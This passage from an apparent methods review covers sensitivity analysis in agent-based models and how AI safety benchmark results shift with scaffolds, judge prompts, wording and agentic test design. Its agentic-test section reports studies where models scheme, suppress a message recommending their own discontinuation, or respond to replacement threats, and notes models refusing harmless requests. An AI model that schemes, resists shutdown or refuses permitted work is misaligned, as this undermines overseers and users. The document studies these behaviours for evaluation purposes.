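Lee and colleagues included the seed in this way when they analysed a version of Schelling's model on a 100-by-100 grid. They also varied the number of agents, the agents' tolerance and the split between the two groups, and counted the agents' moves in each of 1,280 runs. After 100 steps, interactions explained almost 30% of the variance, mainly the one between tolerance and the number of agents. The number of agents explained most of the variance at step 10, but tolerance explained most of it at step 100, so a modeller who stopped early would have identified a different factor as the most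 important.

The number of seeds needed depends on the purpose. To describe a single configuration, a modeller can calculate the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean for larger and larger sets of runs, and stop when the ratio settles. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the ratio is 0.42 after 10 runs and 0.28 after 500, then stays at 0.21 from 1,000 runs onward, so 1,000 runs are enough. This rule works badly when the mean is close to zero, because that inflates the ratio. To compare two configurations, a standard calculation gives about 64 runs of each to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and 18 of each to detect a difference of one standard deviation. Lee and colleagues report that published studies often use too few runs or a number chosen for convenience, commonly 100 or fewer. Too many runs can also mislead, because even a trivial difference then becomes statistically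 significant.

### Three methods on one model

One group of modellers applied three methods to the same agent-based model to find out what each was good for. The agents live on a grid and harvest a resource that regrows and spreads between neighbouring squares. They use energy to move and harvest, breed when they have plenty of it, and die when they run out. The modellers varied 15 factors and recorded the average number of agents between steps 500 and 1,000.

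The modellers began by changing one factor at a time over a wide range, with 11 values per factor and 10 seeds per value, for a total of 1,650 runs. For 11 of the 15 factors, the population died out somewhere in the range. Plots of the results helped them work out why. For example, the population swings more widely when the resource spreads faster, and eventually a downswing reaches zero. A high cost of moving did not lead to a small population, because the agents moved less and harvested where they were.

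They then ran 1,000 random settings with five seeds each and fitted regression equations to predict the population from the factors. The simplest equation explained less than half of the variance, and one with 606 coefficients explained only 70%. Differences between seeds made up less than 1% of the variance, so chance was not the reason for the poor fit. The results were hard to fit because the population died out in many settings and was enormous in a few. A quarter of the variance came from 14 of the 1,000 settings.

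Sobol estimation took 17,000 runs. The first-order indices added up to only 0.46, so interactions explained more than half of the variance. Even with this many runs, some estimates were very imprecise, and their confidence intervals included negative values, which are impossible for a share of variance. The indices were also hard to interpret. The cost of harvesting was influential, but its index did not show whether the cost affected the population's survival, its size or both. The one-at-a-time plots had already shown that a low cost could wipe out the population by widening the swings in its size, and that a high cost made the population smaller.

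The modellers recommended starting with one-at-a-time analysis and then adding a global method. Other specialists prefer to rely on Sobol's method. Starting with one-at-a-time analysis makes sense when a model's population can collapse, because an average over surviving and extinct populations describes neither. But one-at-a-time analysis alone would have missed the enormous populations, which appeared only when several factors changed together.

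A later analysis of the same model used one surrogate to predict whether the population would survive and another to predict the size of surviving populations. The population survived in 243 of 1,000 test settings. The agents' mortality setting strongly affected survival but not size, while the resource's growth rate strongly affected size but not survival. An analysis with a single output would have made this difference harder to see.

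### Testing rules as well as numbers

Apart from the seed, all the factors so far have been numbers. Lee and colleagues did not vary the rule for where an unhappy agent goes in their Schelling analysis, although Hayes suspected this detail of changing the results dramatically. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, object to this common omission. An analysis that varies only numbers leaves much of an agent-based model untested, because the modeller could also have written different rules.

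Modellers distinguish parameters, quantities set from outside the run, from procedures, instructions for how the model develops. The share of like neighbours that Schelling's agents require is a parameter, and "move to the nearest suitable square" is a procedure. A few assumptions are neither, such as the choice of a square grid instead of a network. The model's principles, the ideas that define it, are more fundamental than any of these. Changing a principle produces a new model, so Borgonovo and colleagues leave principles out of the analysis.

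A modeller cannot raise a procedure by 10%, because procedures have no natural scale. Borgonovo and colleagues instead treat the alternative rules as levels of a categorical factor, whose levels are labels with no necessary order. In Schelling's model, the factor "destination" could have the levels "nearest suitable square" and "random vacant square". In a safety evaluation, the choice of judge could be a factor of the same kind. Calculating the variance indices requires only the results at each level, so the modeller can vary rules and numbers in the same experiment.

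The demonstration uses the Garbage Can Model, a classic simulation of how organisations make decisions. In the model, participants, problems, solutions and choice opportunities exist independently and meet more or less by accident. In the version that Borgonovo and colleagues used, 25 participants, 25 problems, 25 solutions and either 25 or 40 opportunities move at random over a grid of 195 cells. When a participant, a solution and an opportunity meet in a cell without a problem, the participant makes a decision that solves nothing, known as a decision by oversight. If there is a problem in the cell, the participants can solve it only if their combined ability, multiplied by the efficiency of the best solution present, exceeds the problem's difficulty, and this is known as a decision by resolution. Otherwise they are stuck until another opportunity arrives and carries the hardest problem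 away, which counts as a flight.

The model has separate procedures for participants, problems and solutions, and each can be anarchic or hierarchical. A problem can come up at any opportunity under anarchy, but only at opportunities no more important than the problem under hierarchy. The table gives the six steps of the protocol and what Borgonovo and colleagues did at each.

| Step | What the modeller decides | Garbage Can test |
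|---|---|---|
| Output of interest | Which result to study, and whether to use its average, its spread or the chance of crossing a threshold | Average share of decisions by resolution |
| Goal | Whether to rank factors, find the direction of their effects, measure interactions or check a conclusion | All four |
| Elements | Which parameters, procedures and other assumptions to vary | Three procedures and seven parameters |
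| Method and design | Which measures to calculate, and which settings to run | First-order and total-order indices and two other measures, from every combination of levels |
| Values | Which levels or ranges to give each factor | Two levels for four factors, three levels for six |
| Communication | Which charts suit the goal | Ranked bars, plots of individual changes, histograms of interactions |

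The other two measures compare the whole distribution of results with the distribution when one factor is fixed. They are useful when a few extreme results dominate the variance, as in the harvesting model.

Four factors have two levels and six have three, which makes 2⁴ × 3⁶ = 11,664 configurations. Borgonovo and colleagues ran each with 100 seeds, for more than 1.1 million runs, which was feasible because the model is fast. On average, 10.3% of decisions were made by resolution, 65.4% by oversight and 24.3% by flight.

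The rule for problems mattered most on all four measures. The number of opportunities came second, followed by the rules for solutions and participants. The six ability, efficiency and difficulty parameters ranked low. To check whether this was only because their ranges were narrow, Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the analysis with ranges almost as wide as the model allows, and their findings did not change.

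To check whether a conclusion held across all configurations, they compared pairs that differed in only one factor and tested whether each difference in results was larger than chance would explain. They tested two conjectures this way. The first was that a hierarchy of problems lowers the share of decisions made by resolution. With a hierarchy, the share fell on average from about 11.5% to 9%, and no pair of configurations showed a statistically significant increase.

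The second conjecture was that more opportunities raise the share. This was true on average, but in 26.5% of the comparisons more opportunities lowered the share. More opportunities always raised it when problems were hierarchical, but with anarchic problems they raised it in 47% of the comparisons and lowered it in the rest. A modeller who fixed the rule for problems at "hierarchical" could have varied the other nine factors and still wrongly reported that the conclusion always holds.

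Borgonovo and colleagues also found that 43 of the 45 possible pairwise interactions were statistically significant, but with over a million runs even tiny interactions would be. The size of the strongest interaction is better evidence that interactions matter. It was between the number of opportunities and the rule for problems, and it averaged 2.8 percentage points, while the average share of decisions by resolution was only about 10%. Interactions also affected the practical advice. Modellers who varied one factor at a time would have recommended letting both problems and solutions drift freely, whereas the best combination in the full experiment had a hierarchy of solutions.

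The protocol leaves some difficult judgements to the modeller, such as whether a change varies the model or creates a new one. A rule that assigned participants optimally would create a new model, because it would contradict the idea that they meet problems by accident. Other cases are less clear, and Borgonovo and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line in general. Choosing which levels to test is also difficult. A range can cover infinitely many values of a parameter, but there is no comparable way to cover all the rules that someone might write, so an analysis with two rules supports conclusions about those two only.

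They also suggest that a modeller may concentrate on "elements of interest", which are central to the research question, and leave "incidental" ones fixed. In their own test, they concentrated on anarchy versus hierarchy, which is what the Garbage Can Model is about, and never changed the incidental rule for distributing ability among participants. This is reasonable for understanding what drives a model. It is the wrong priority for testing whether implementation choices affect a conclusion, because those choices are incidental by definition. The same protocol works for both purposes, but the modeller has to choose different factors at the third step.

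A full factorial design takes too long to run on slower models. The modeller can instead vary several factors together as a group, use a surrogate, or use a fractional factorial design. A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations, chosen so that the modeller can still estimate certain interactions, such as all those between two factors. To use it, the modeller has to assume that more complicated interactions are small.

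### Psychology's multiverse

Psychologists have a similar problem when they analyse data. Suppose a researcher uses survey data to test whether people who sleep badly are more irritable. The researcher has to decide how to exclude careless respondents, how to score sleep and which background variables to adjust for. Three exclusion rules, two ways of scoring and four sets of background variables make 24 possible analyses, and a journal article may report only one. Readers then cannot tell whether the other 23 would have given the same result, or whether the researcher tried several and kept the best.

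In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs the study under many defensible sets of choices and reports all the results. If sleep and irritability go together in 22 of the 24 analyses, readers can check which choices the two exceptions share. If they go together in only three of the 24, the finding depends on choices that other researchers could reasonably have made differently.

In a specification-curve analysis, the researcher charts the same 24 estimates from smallest to largest and marks under each one the choices that produced it. The chart makes it easy to see, for example, whether all the low estimates use the same exclusion rule. Because all the analyses use the same people, the 22 positive results don't amount to 22 independent confirmations. To test the results as a whole, the researcher can shuffle the data many times to remove any real link between sleep and irritability, rerun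 all 24 analyses after each shuffle, and check how often chance alone produces an equally strong set of results.

A multiverse analysis resembles a full factorial design in which all the factors are implementation choices. It differs from a global sensitivity analysis mainly in what it reports. A multiverse analysis displays the results so that readers can see whether the conclusion holds, while a global sensitivity analysis calculates how much of the variation each choice explains. The choice that explains the most variation may not be the one that changes the conclusion. For example, one choice might move an estimate from 10 to 20 and explain most of the variance while leaving the effect positive, whereas another might move it only from 1 to −1 and reverse the conclusion. Anyone with the complete set of results can report both how much variation each choice explains and whether the conclusion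 holds.

Multiverse analysis also depends on which analyses people consider defensible. Adding many poor ways of scoring sleep can hide a real association, and leaving out inconvenient options can make a weak finding look solid. The count of 22 out of 24 gives each analysis equal weight, however well justified it is, so it is not the probability that the finding is true.

### How often modellers do this

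Most agent-based modellers have done much less. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a survey of the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* and *Ecological Modelling* for 2009 and 2010. Only 12% of the simulation studies in one journal and 24% in the other included a serious sensitivity analysis. *Applications of Agent-Based Modelling and Simulation in the Agri-Food Supply Chains* (Utomo, Onggo and Eldridge, 2017) later reviewed 58 articles published before February 2016. According to Borgonovo and colleagues' summary of that review, 28% of the papers had no sensitivity analysis, 68% had a basic one and 4%, or about two papers, had something more systematic.

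These counts are old and cover only a few fields, and the surveys set different standards, so they can't show whether practice improved between them. But Borgonovo and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the literature, where most authors who do a sensitivity analysis select some parameters in advance, vary them one at a time and check whether the main conclusion still looks right on a graph. Lack of training is probably part of the reason, since many of the ecologists and social scientists who build these models never studied experimental design. Few studies vary parameters and procedures together, which Borgonovo and colleagues tentatively attribute to the lack of a systematic framework for doing so.

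## How much do safety results depend on prompts, scaffolds and judges?

Safety results can depend heavily on prompts, scaffolds and judges. In one experiment, the share of the same model responses counted as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending only on how the judge's instructions were worded. Other choices barely matter, and it is hard to guess in advance which ones will. Most experiments so far vary one part of the configuration and fix the rest, so there is little evidence about how parts such as the scaffold and the judge interact.

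### Scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to six language models directly and through three scaffolds. This produced 60,112 scored responses on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items:

- BBQ tests for social bias. Some of its passages don't contain the answer, and the unbiased response is then that nobody can tell.
- TruthfulQA asks about things that many people get wrong.
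- A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that look similar.
- A sycophancy benchmark tests whether a model gives its own opinion or the one that the user seems to want.

The ReAct scaffold lets the model reason and use simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second call to the same model criticises the answer, which the model can then revise once. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into smaller ones, sends each to a separate call (a "worker"), and uses a final call to combine the workers' answers.

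When the models answered directly, 75.9% of their responses were safe, though "safe" means something different on each benchmark. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safe share by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras chose beforehand as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe response in every 14.

| Model | Safe responses, direct (%) | Change under map-reduce (points) | Sycophancy score, direct (%) | Sycophancy score, map-reduce (%) |
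|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −15.5 | 49.0 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | −15.1 | 34.6 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −6.9 | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −6.1 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +0.9 | 11.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | +0.8 | – | – |

The sycophancy score is the share of responses that resist the user's opinion, so higher is better. Gemini has no sycophancy score because Gringras excluded its answers to those items, which came from an older version of Gemini.

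Map-reduce lowered scores mostly on BBQ and TruthfulQA, both multiple-choice tests. When the scaffold split a question, it usually dropped the answer options. Gringras recorded 150 runs and found option markers in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. The workers therefore answered an open question, and the final call, which did have the options, had to pick one based on their answers.

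To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt, along with an instruction to consider them, and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. For DeepSeek, the counts were 162, 101 and 141. Llama 4 gave 158 safe answers when asked directly and 143 under map-reduce, with or without the options. Losing the options seems to explain much of the drop for some models and none of it for others, although the added instruction may also have helped.

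This makes the 7.3-point drop hard to interpret. Anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold will get the lower score. But real users seldom ask multiple-choice questions, so the drop is poor evidence that a map-reduce product would give them worse responses.

The small average effects of the other scaffolds can also conceal large effects on individual benchmarks. The multi-agent scaffold raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points, but it cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose answer is in the passage, perhaps because the critic made the models too reluctant to name anyone. The wording of the prompts inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. In a separate experiment, Gringras fixed the number of calls at four and changed only the instructions for reviewing the answer. BBQ scores moved by less than 4 points with mild instructions but fell in all six models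 with forceful warnings about bias, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2.

The map-reduce result is fairly robust. It appeared in all 18 versions of a small specification-curve analysis that varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers. But Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Excluding Opus's results, the drop is 5.6 points. The scaffolds are also simple, without web search or memory, and the benchmarks don't test for dangerous abilities or deception.

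### Why 0.5% of the variance can hide large effects

Gringras calculated that scaffold choice explains only 0.5% of the variance in the results, while benchmark choice explains 15.1%. Yet on the same sycophancy items, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Scaffolds explain so little of the variance partly because each result is a single response scored 1 or 0, and such scores vary a lot from item to item. The average rate of safe responses was 68.6% under map-reduce, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.9% in direct use. The variance of these four rates, as proportions, is about 0.0009. If 73.7% of all responses are safe, the variance of the individual scores is 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194. The first variance is 0.4% of the second, close to Gringras's figure. A scaffold can therefore make one more response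 in 14 unsafe and still explain almost none of the variance. Benchmarks explain more because their average scores differ much more, from 33.8% for sycophancy to 90.8% for BBQ in direct use.

The opposite shifts also cancel out, so the average change under map-reduce is only +0.4 points across the five models with sycophancy scores. Like a first-order index, the 0.5% variance share leaves out interactions. A total-order index would count the shifts in both Opus and Llama. Someone about to deploy Opus 4.6 with map-reduce needs the result for that combination, which neither the average nor the variance share provides.

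### Multiple choice or open answers

Losing the answer options had such a large effect that Gringras also tested question format separately. Five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, giving 4,400 responses in total.

| Test | Multiple choice (%) | Open answer (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
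| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI systems | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Open-ended questions gave higher scores on the three safety tests and a lower score on MMLU, so neither format is easier on every test. The gap also depends on the model. On sycophancy, it was 32.9 points for Opus 4.6 and 2.9 for GPT-5.2.

But changing the format also changed the scoring. Code marked the multiple-choice answers, and an LLM judge marked the open ones. A lenient judge would produce some of the same gaps. The table therefore compares two complete ways of testing a model, and we can't tell from it how much the models' behaviour changed. There were also only 10 items on facts about AI systems and 30 from TruthfulQA.

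### Judges and parsers

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, changed only the judge's instructions. Six models each responded once to each of 400 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged these responses under 12 different prompts.

All 12 prompts defined harm as specific information that someone could use to carry out the behaviour. Six told the judge to assess the response claim by claim, and six told it to assess the response as a whole. Within each group, three of the six prompts also gave the judge an expert persona. This makes four types of prompt, and Zhang wrote three versions of each that were meant to be equivalent.

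| Target model | Lowest harmful rate (%) | Highest harmful rate (%) | Largest range within one type of prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 |

The planned differences between prompts had small effects. On average, the harmful rate was 13.6% when the judge assessed whole responses and 10.7% when it assessed them claim by claim. Prompts without a persona gave 12.9%, and those with one gave 11.4%. Versions meant to be equivalent differed much more. DeepSeek V3's rate was 13.3% when the prompt described the judge as "an expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% when it used "a seasoned content safety specialist", with similarly small changes elsewhere in the text. For five of the six models, the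 third version gave the highest rate in all four types of prompt.

The ranking of the models varied less between prompts than the rates did. Any two prompts typically gave a different order for only about one of the 15 pairs of models. To test how stable each pair's order was, Zhang drew 1,000 random resamples of the 400 behaviours and counted those in which the order changed between prompts. It changed in 83.6% of the resamples for GLM-5 and Sonnet, and in 67.9% for Kimi and Sonnet. This test is strict, because the order counts as changed even if only one of the 12 prompts reverses it.

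DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every prompt, and its position was stable in the resamples. MiniMax M2 had the lowest rate under all 12 prompts, once tied with GPT-4.1, but these two models changed places in 51.5% of the resamples. It is therefore unclear which of them is safer, although Zhang says MiniMax M2's position was as stable as DeepSeek V3's.

Much of the disagreement was about copyright. The harmful rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of the 400 behaviours, so this variation alone can move the overall rate by about 10 points. Judges understandably disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a song is harmful.

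The ranges were 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. This is only somewhat reassuring, because 4.3 points is large compared with the average harmful rate for chemical and biological requests, which was 5.5%. The range for harassment was zero because no response in that category counted as harmful under any prompt.

Zhang had no human labels, so we don't know which of the 12 prompts is the most accurate. The paper also doesn't explain why an appendix on unreadable verdicts gives GLM-5 a range of 6.4 points instead of 18.6. The appendix may use data from a second experiment with three judges. In that experiment, GLM-5 as a judge found more harm than Sonnet or MiniMax did. But GLM-5 used only the third version of each prompt, which was also the strictest when Sonnet was the judge, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the judge and how much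 from the wording.

Cruder scoring can distort results more. An earlier version of Gringras's study identified refusals by searching for typical phrases. When Gringras replaced this method with an LLM judge, only one of five exploratory findings stayed about the same. For example, DeepSeek's apparent decline of 14.2 points became a rise of 3.6 points. The apparent rate at which information leaked between calls fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.

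Parsers can also affect safety results. Under map-reduce, the parser could not read 5.7% of Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers. The model's safety score on those tests falls by 14.7 points if the evaluator counts those answers as unsafe and by 10.7 points if the evaluator excludes them. Gringras also found an error in a text-matching rule that had produced a spurious 48-point difference.

### The wording of the task

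Researchers have known for several years that language models' answers can depend on trivial formatting, such as extra spaces or the order of the options. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, collected 250 million responses to study such effects jointly. They took 7,800 multiple-choice questions and varied the instructions (13 versions), the order of the options (6), their labels (6), the separators between them (7) and whether the prompt included worked examples (2), giving 6,552 versions of each question.

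Accuracy often varied by more than 10 points, and the ranking of the models changed too. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of OLMo, a small model, ranged from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The design may partly explain this range, because one of the tested answer orders puts the correct option first. A model that nearly always picks the first option would get almost everything right in that version and almost everything wrong in some others. Adding worked examples reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

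The dataset is valuable because it varies several factors at once, but it measures ability rather than safety and covers only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. A leading model would not necessarily show ranges like OLMo's.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison for safety in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in its standard wording and in four other forms, such as a paraphrase and a translation. The average rate of unsafe responses varied little across forms, from about 8% to 13%. Only six of the 20 comparisons with the standard wording showed a statistically significant difference, and in most of those six the other form produced fewer unsafe responses.

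The results for individual requests were less stable. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe response in the standard wording but an unsafe one in at least one other form. To rule out chance, Zhou and colleagues repeated the standard wording five times at temperature 0 with two of the models. The texts often differed, but no safe response became unsafe. In a parallel test with 250 harmless requests, the models answered 6% to 18% in the standard wording but refused them in another form, so rewording doesn't simply weaken a model's safeguards.

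Zhou and colleagues conclude that testing a single wording underestimates the danger. This is true of the risk that a determined person could get help by rephrasing, since trying more wordings can only reveal more failures. The standard wording did give roughly the right estimate of how often the model helps with a typical request, but it could not be used to identify which requests were risky.

Random sampling also makes safety results vary when the temperature is above 0. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three samples per prompt.

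Rewording doesn't always matter, even for single scores. *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests whether models put a business goal ahead of safety, paraphrased the goal in its scenarios. No score moved by more than 5 points in the four models it checked.

### Agentic tests

When a model acts over many turns, more details could affect the result, and there is less evidence about them. The most thorough study is the UK AI Security Institute's *Propensity Inference*, for which Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 simulated workplaces where a model has an opportunity to do something people would disapprove of. In one of them, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

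They varied 12 features of these environments independently and at random, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Six features were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its own aims. Examples are whether the agent faces replacement and whether its goals conflict with those of the people around it. The other six included instructions about how to behave, the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and the name of the tag the model writes its reasoning in.

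The two groups explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. Stated goals, goal conflicts, warnings against misbehaviour and instructions about acting independently had the largest effects. The names of the reasoning tags had very small effects, so evaluators can probably worry less about that implementation choice. More irrelevant material was associated with more misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, less in Meta's and no clear change in Google's. Comparing these companies' models in a sparse environment could therefore give a different result from comparing them in a realistic, cluttered one.

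This is close to the global sensitivity analysis that agent-based modellers recommend, since all the features vary together. But the statistical model adds up separate effects for each feature and has no interaction terms, so it can't show whether, for example, a threat matters only when there is also a goal conflict.

The behaviour was also difficult to study because it was rare. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their environments, so they changed the environments until some appeared. They tried the changes on randomly chosen settings and models to avoid favouring one explanation. Even so, the absolute rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, so the study concentrates on how the rates change.

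In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) switched features on and off in 400 agentic tasks and measured how often models schemed, or secretly pursued a goal other than their task. With everything switched off, the rates were about 22% to 32%. Giving the agent an explicit long-term goal raised them to 74% to 81% in the four models for which they report this comparison. Pressure alone, such as a threat of replacement, added only 2 to 8.5 percentage points.

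These rates are inflated because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it during a trial run that included a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it. Järviniemi and colleagues warn about this kind of selection. If researchers choose scenarios because they produced scheming with a goal present, the scheming rate will probably fall somewhat when they remove the goal, even if the goal had no effect. A difference of more than 40 points is probably too large to come entirely from selection, but selection makes its exact size unreliable.

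Several groups have tested the same model in different scaffolds, often called "harnesses". *V³AST-Bench* (2026) reports that the choice of scaffold affects safety more in stronger coding models than in weaker ones, and that the same task could end in harm in one scaffold but not in another. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) also found that safety behaviour can change when a model runs inside a scaffold for scientific work, but its researchers don't yet know which parts of the scaffold are responsible. Access to tools may be one of them. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models with no violations as plain chatbots committed some once they could use tools, though the scenarios were designed to provoke failures.

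Scaffolds affect tests of ability. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Evaluators should expect similar differences in tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking.

Limits on the length of a run are even harder to compare, because some evaluators limit tokens, others turns and others time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which describes this problem, allows up to 50 million tokens per attempt for a set of hacking challenges and 100 million for a longer one. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) used a limit of 60 steps in one set-up and 150 messages in another, and notes that these aren't directly comparable because one step can contain several messages. When the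 agent never reached the risky step, it counts the safety criteria separately instead of recording them as met.

Many agentic tests are also too small to detect moderate effects. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), each model attempted 156 tasks in each language, so a difference of 2 percentage points is about three tasks. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a test with gradually escalating requests, ran each model only once on each sequence, and its developers acknowledge that they can't estimate how much results would vary between runs. *HarnessRisk* (2026) does better, with three runs of 128 cases, but it tested two of its six models in only one of its three scaffolds. None of these studies varies the scenario, scaffold, limits and judge together.

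### Which conclusions hold up

Single rates are the least dependable results. A statement such as "13% of this model's responses are harmful" means little without the judge's prompt, and adding test items would not fix that. Rankings of models with similar scores are also fragile, as the comparison of GLM-5 and Sonnet showed.

Large differences between models tend to persist when the judge's wording changes. In Zhang's data, DeepSeek V3's lowest harmful rate under any prompt (13.3%) is well above GPT-4.1's highest (5.2%), so two evaluators with different judge prompts would agree that GPT-4.1 is safer. They might disagree about DeepSeek V3 and Sonnet. DeepSeek V3 has the higher rate under every shared prompt, but one evaluator could report 13.3% for DeepSeek V3 while another, using a stricter prompt, reports 21.9% for Sonnet. Comparing numbers from different papers is therefore riskier than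 comparing models within one paper.

Changing the task or the scaffold can shrink or reverse even large differences between models. In Zhou and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate of unsafe responses in the standard wording, at 18.9%. In another form, its rate was 6.8%, the second lowest of the five models. In Gringras's tests, Opus 4.6 scored 18 points higher than Llama 4 in direct use, but less than 2 points higher under map-reduce. On the sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 scored 15 points higher than Opus in multiple choice and 15 points lower in open answers.

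Gringras also estimated how reliably one combined score would rank models across these benchmarks, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, which is too wide to tell whether the score is useless or very good.

The direction of a strong effect may be easier to establish than a rate. When Järviniemi and colleagues found that a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect on a particular model in a particular environment, the effect was to increase misbehaviour 92% of the time. Human oversight, and whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything, had much less consistent effects.

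## Does ODD work when the simulated agents are language models?

ODD still works for describing the world around the agents, such as who meets whom and in what order, but it has no place for the details that determine how a language-model agent acts. An extension called ODD+LLM adds a place for them. Its developers have shown that overlooking a single instruction can completely change a simulation's outcome, but not yet that their format helps anyone rebuild a simulation.

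### What the ordinary format lacks

If a modeller replaces the counters in Schelling's game with language models, an ordinary ODD can still describe the board, the order of moves and the starting positions. The submodels element is harder to write. It used to contain the rule "move if fewer than half of your neighbours are like you". Now the program describes the neighbourhood in words, adds a persona and perhaps a record of earlier moves, and asks the language model whether to stay or move. The reply is partly random. A parser extracts the decision from it, and the program needs a rule for replies that don't contain one.

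An author could write that "agents have demographic personas and decide whether to move" and seem to have completed the element, but a replicator would have to guess almost everything. Downes and colleagues found this problem in YuLan-OneSim, which generates simulations from ODD descriptions. The descriptions cover the types of agents and how they interact, but not which language model runs, how the program builds prompts or how it reads the replies, so these details are set later in code templates.

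### The five blocks of ODD+LLM

ODD+LLM keeps ODD's seven elements and inserts five blocks between the design concepts and initialization.

| Block | Number of items | What the author records |
|---|---|---|
| A. Architecture | 9 | What the agent has in view at each step, what it stores and retrieves, its possible actions and tools, how agents communicate |
| B. Identity | 6 | Where the personas come from, their exact text, how they differ, whether they change during a run |
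| C. Inference configuration | 2, plus 6 for each model role | Whether calls run one after another or at once; for each role, the model version, provider, sampling settings and any extra training |
| D. Behavioural submodel | 2, plus 15 for each call | Who acts when, and whether one step's output feeds into the next; for each call, how the program builds the prompt and turns the reply into an action |
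| E. Validation | 10 | What the results are compared with, the number of runs, the spread, and whether anyone tested other wordings |

Blocks C and D get longer as the simulation gets more complicated. Block C has a record for each model role, which is a job that a language model does. A judge that scores the agents' messages therefore needs its own record, even if it uses the same model as the agents. Block D can have a record for each place where the program calls a language model. If there are many, the author describes the most important one in full and lists the rest.

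Block D replaces the missing rule. Each record has a signature (the call's inputs and outputs), a binding (how the program turns the inputs into a prompt) and a resolution (how it turns the reply into an action). A last item lists any outside software library that does part of this work, with its version.

### One call in detail

Downes and colleagues provide a complete record for a naming game, a simulation that Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli published in 2025. The program repeatedly pairs agents from a population of 24, and each agent in a pair chooses the letter M or Q. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. No agent sees the whole population, yet nearly all of them eventually use the same letter.

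The inputs in the *signature* are the persona, the agent's last five interactions, its score and the two letters. The output is a single letter.

The *binding* has seven items, including the full text of the instructions. The instructions describe the language model as an observer of the game who must predict what "Player 1" will choose next. A table lists the five most recent interactions, newest first. The program shuffles the order of the two letters for every call, so that the model can't favour one letter because it always comes first. The binding also specifies the order of the prompt's parts, the token limit and what to cut if the prompt gets too long.

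The *resolution* has five items. The parser looks for the word "CHOICE:" followed by one of the letters. If it finds none, it looks for the last line containing only a valid letter. If that fails too, the program sends the same prompt up to three more times, and if every retry fails, it picks a letter at random. The other agents see only a valid letter, so they can't tell that anything went wrong. The last item is the failure rate, which was 127 in about 32,000 calls, or 0.4%. This is a result rather than a rule, but readers need it to judge whether the rules for failures matter.

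### Eight versions of the naming game

To test how much such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt the game from the published description. They identified six choices a replicator would have to make and changed them one at a time, running each version with 20 seeds.

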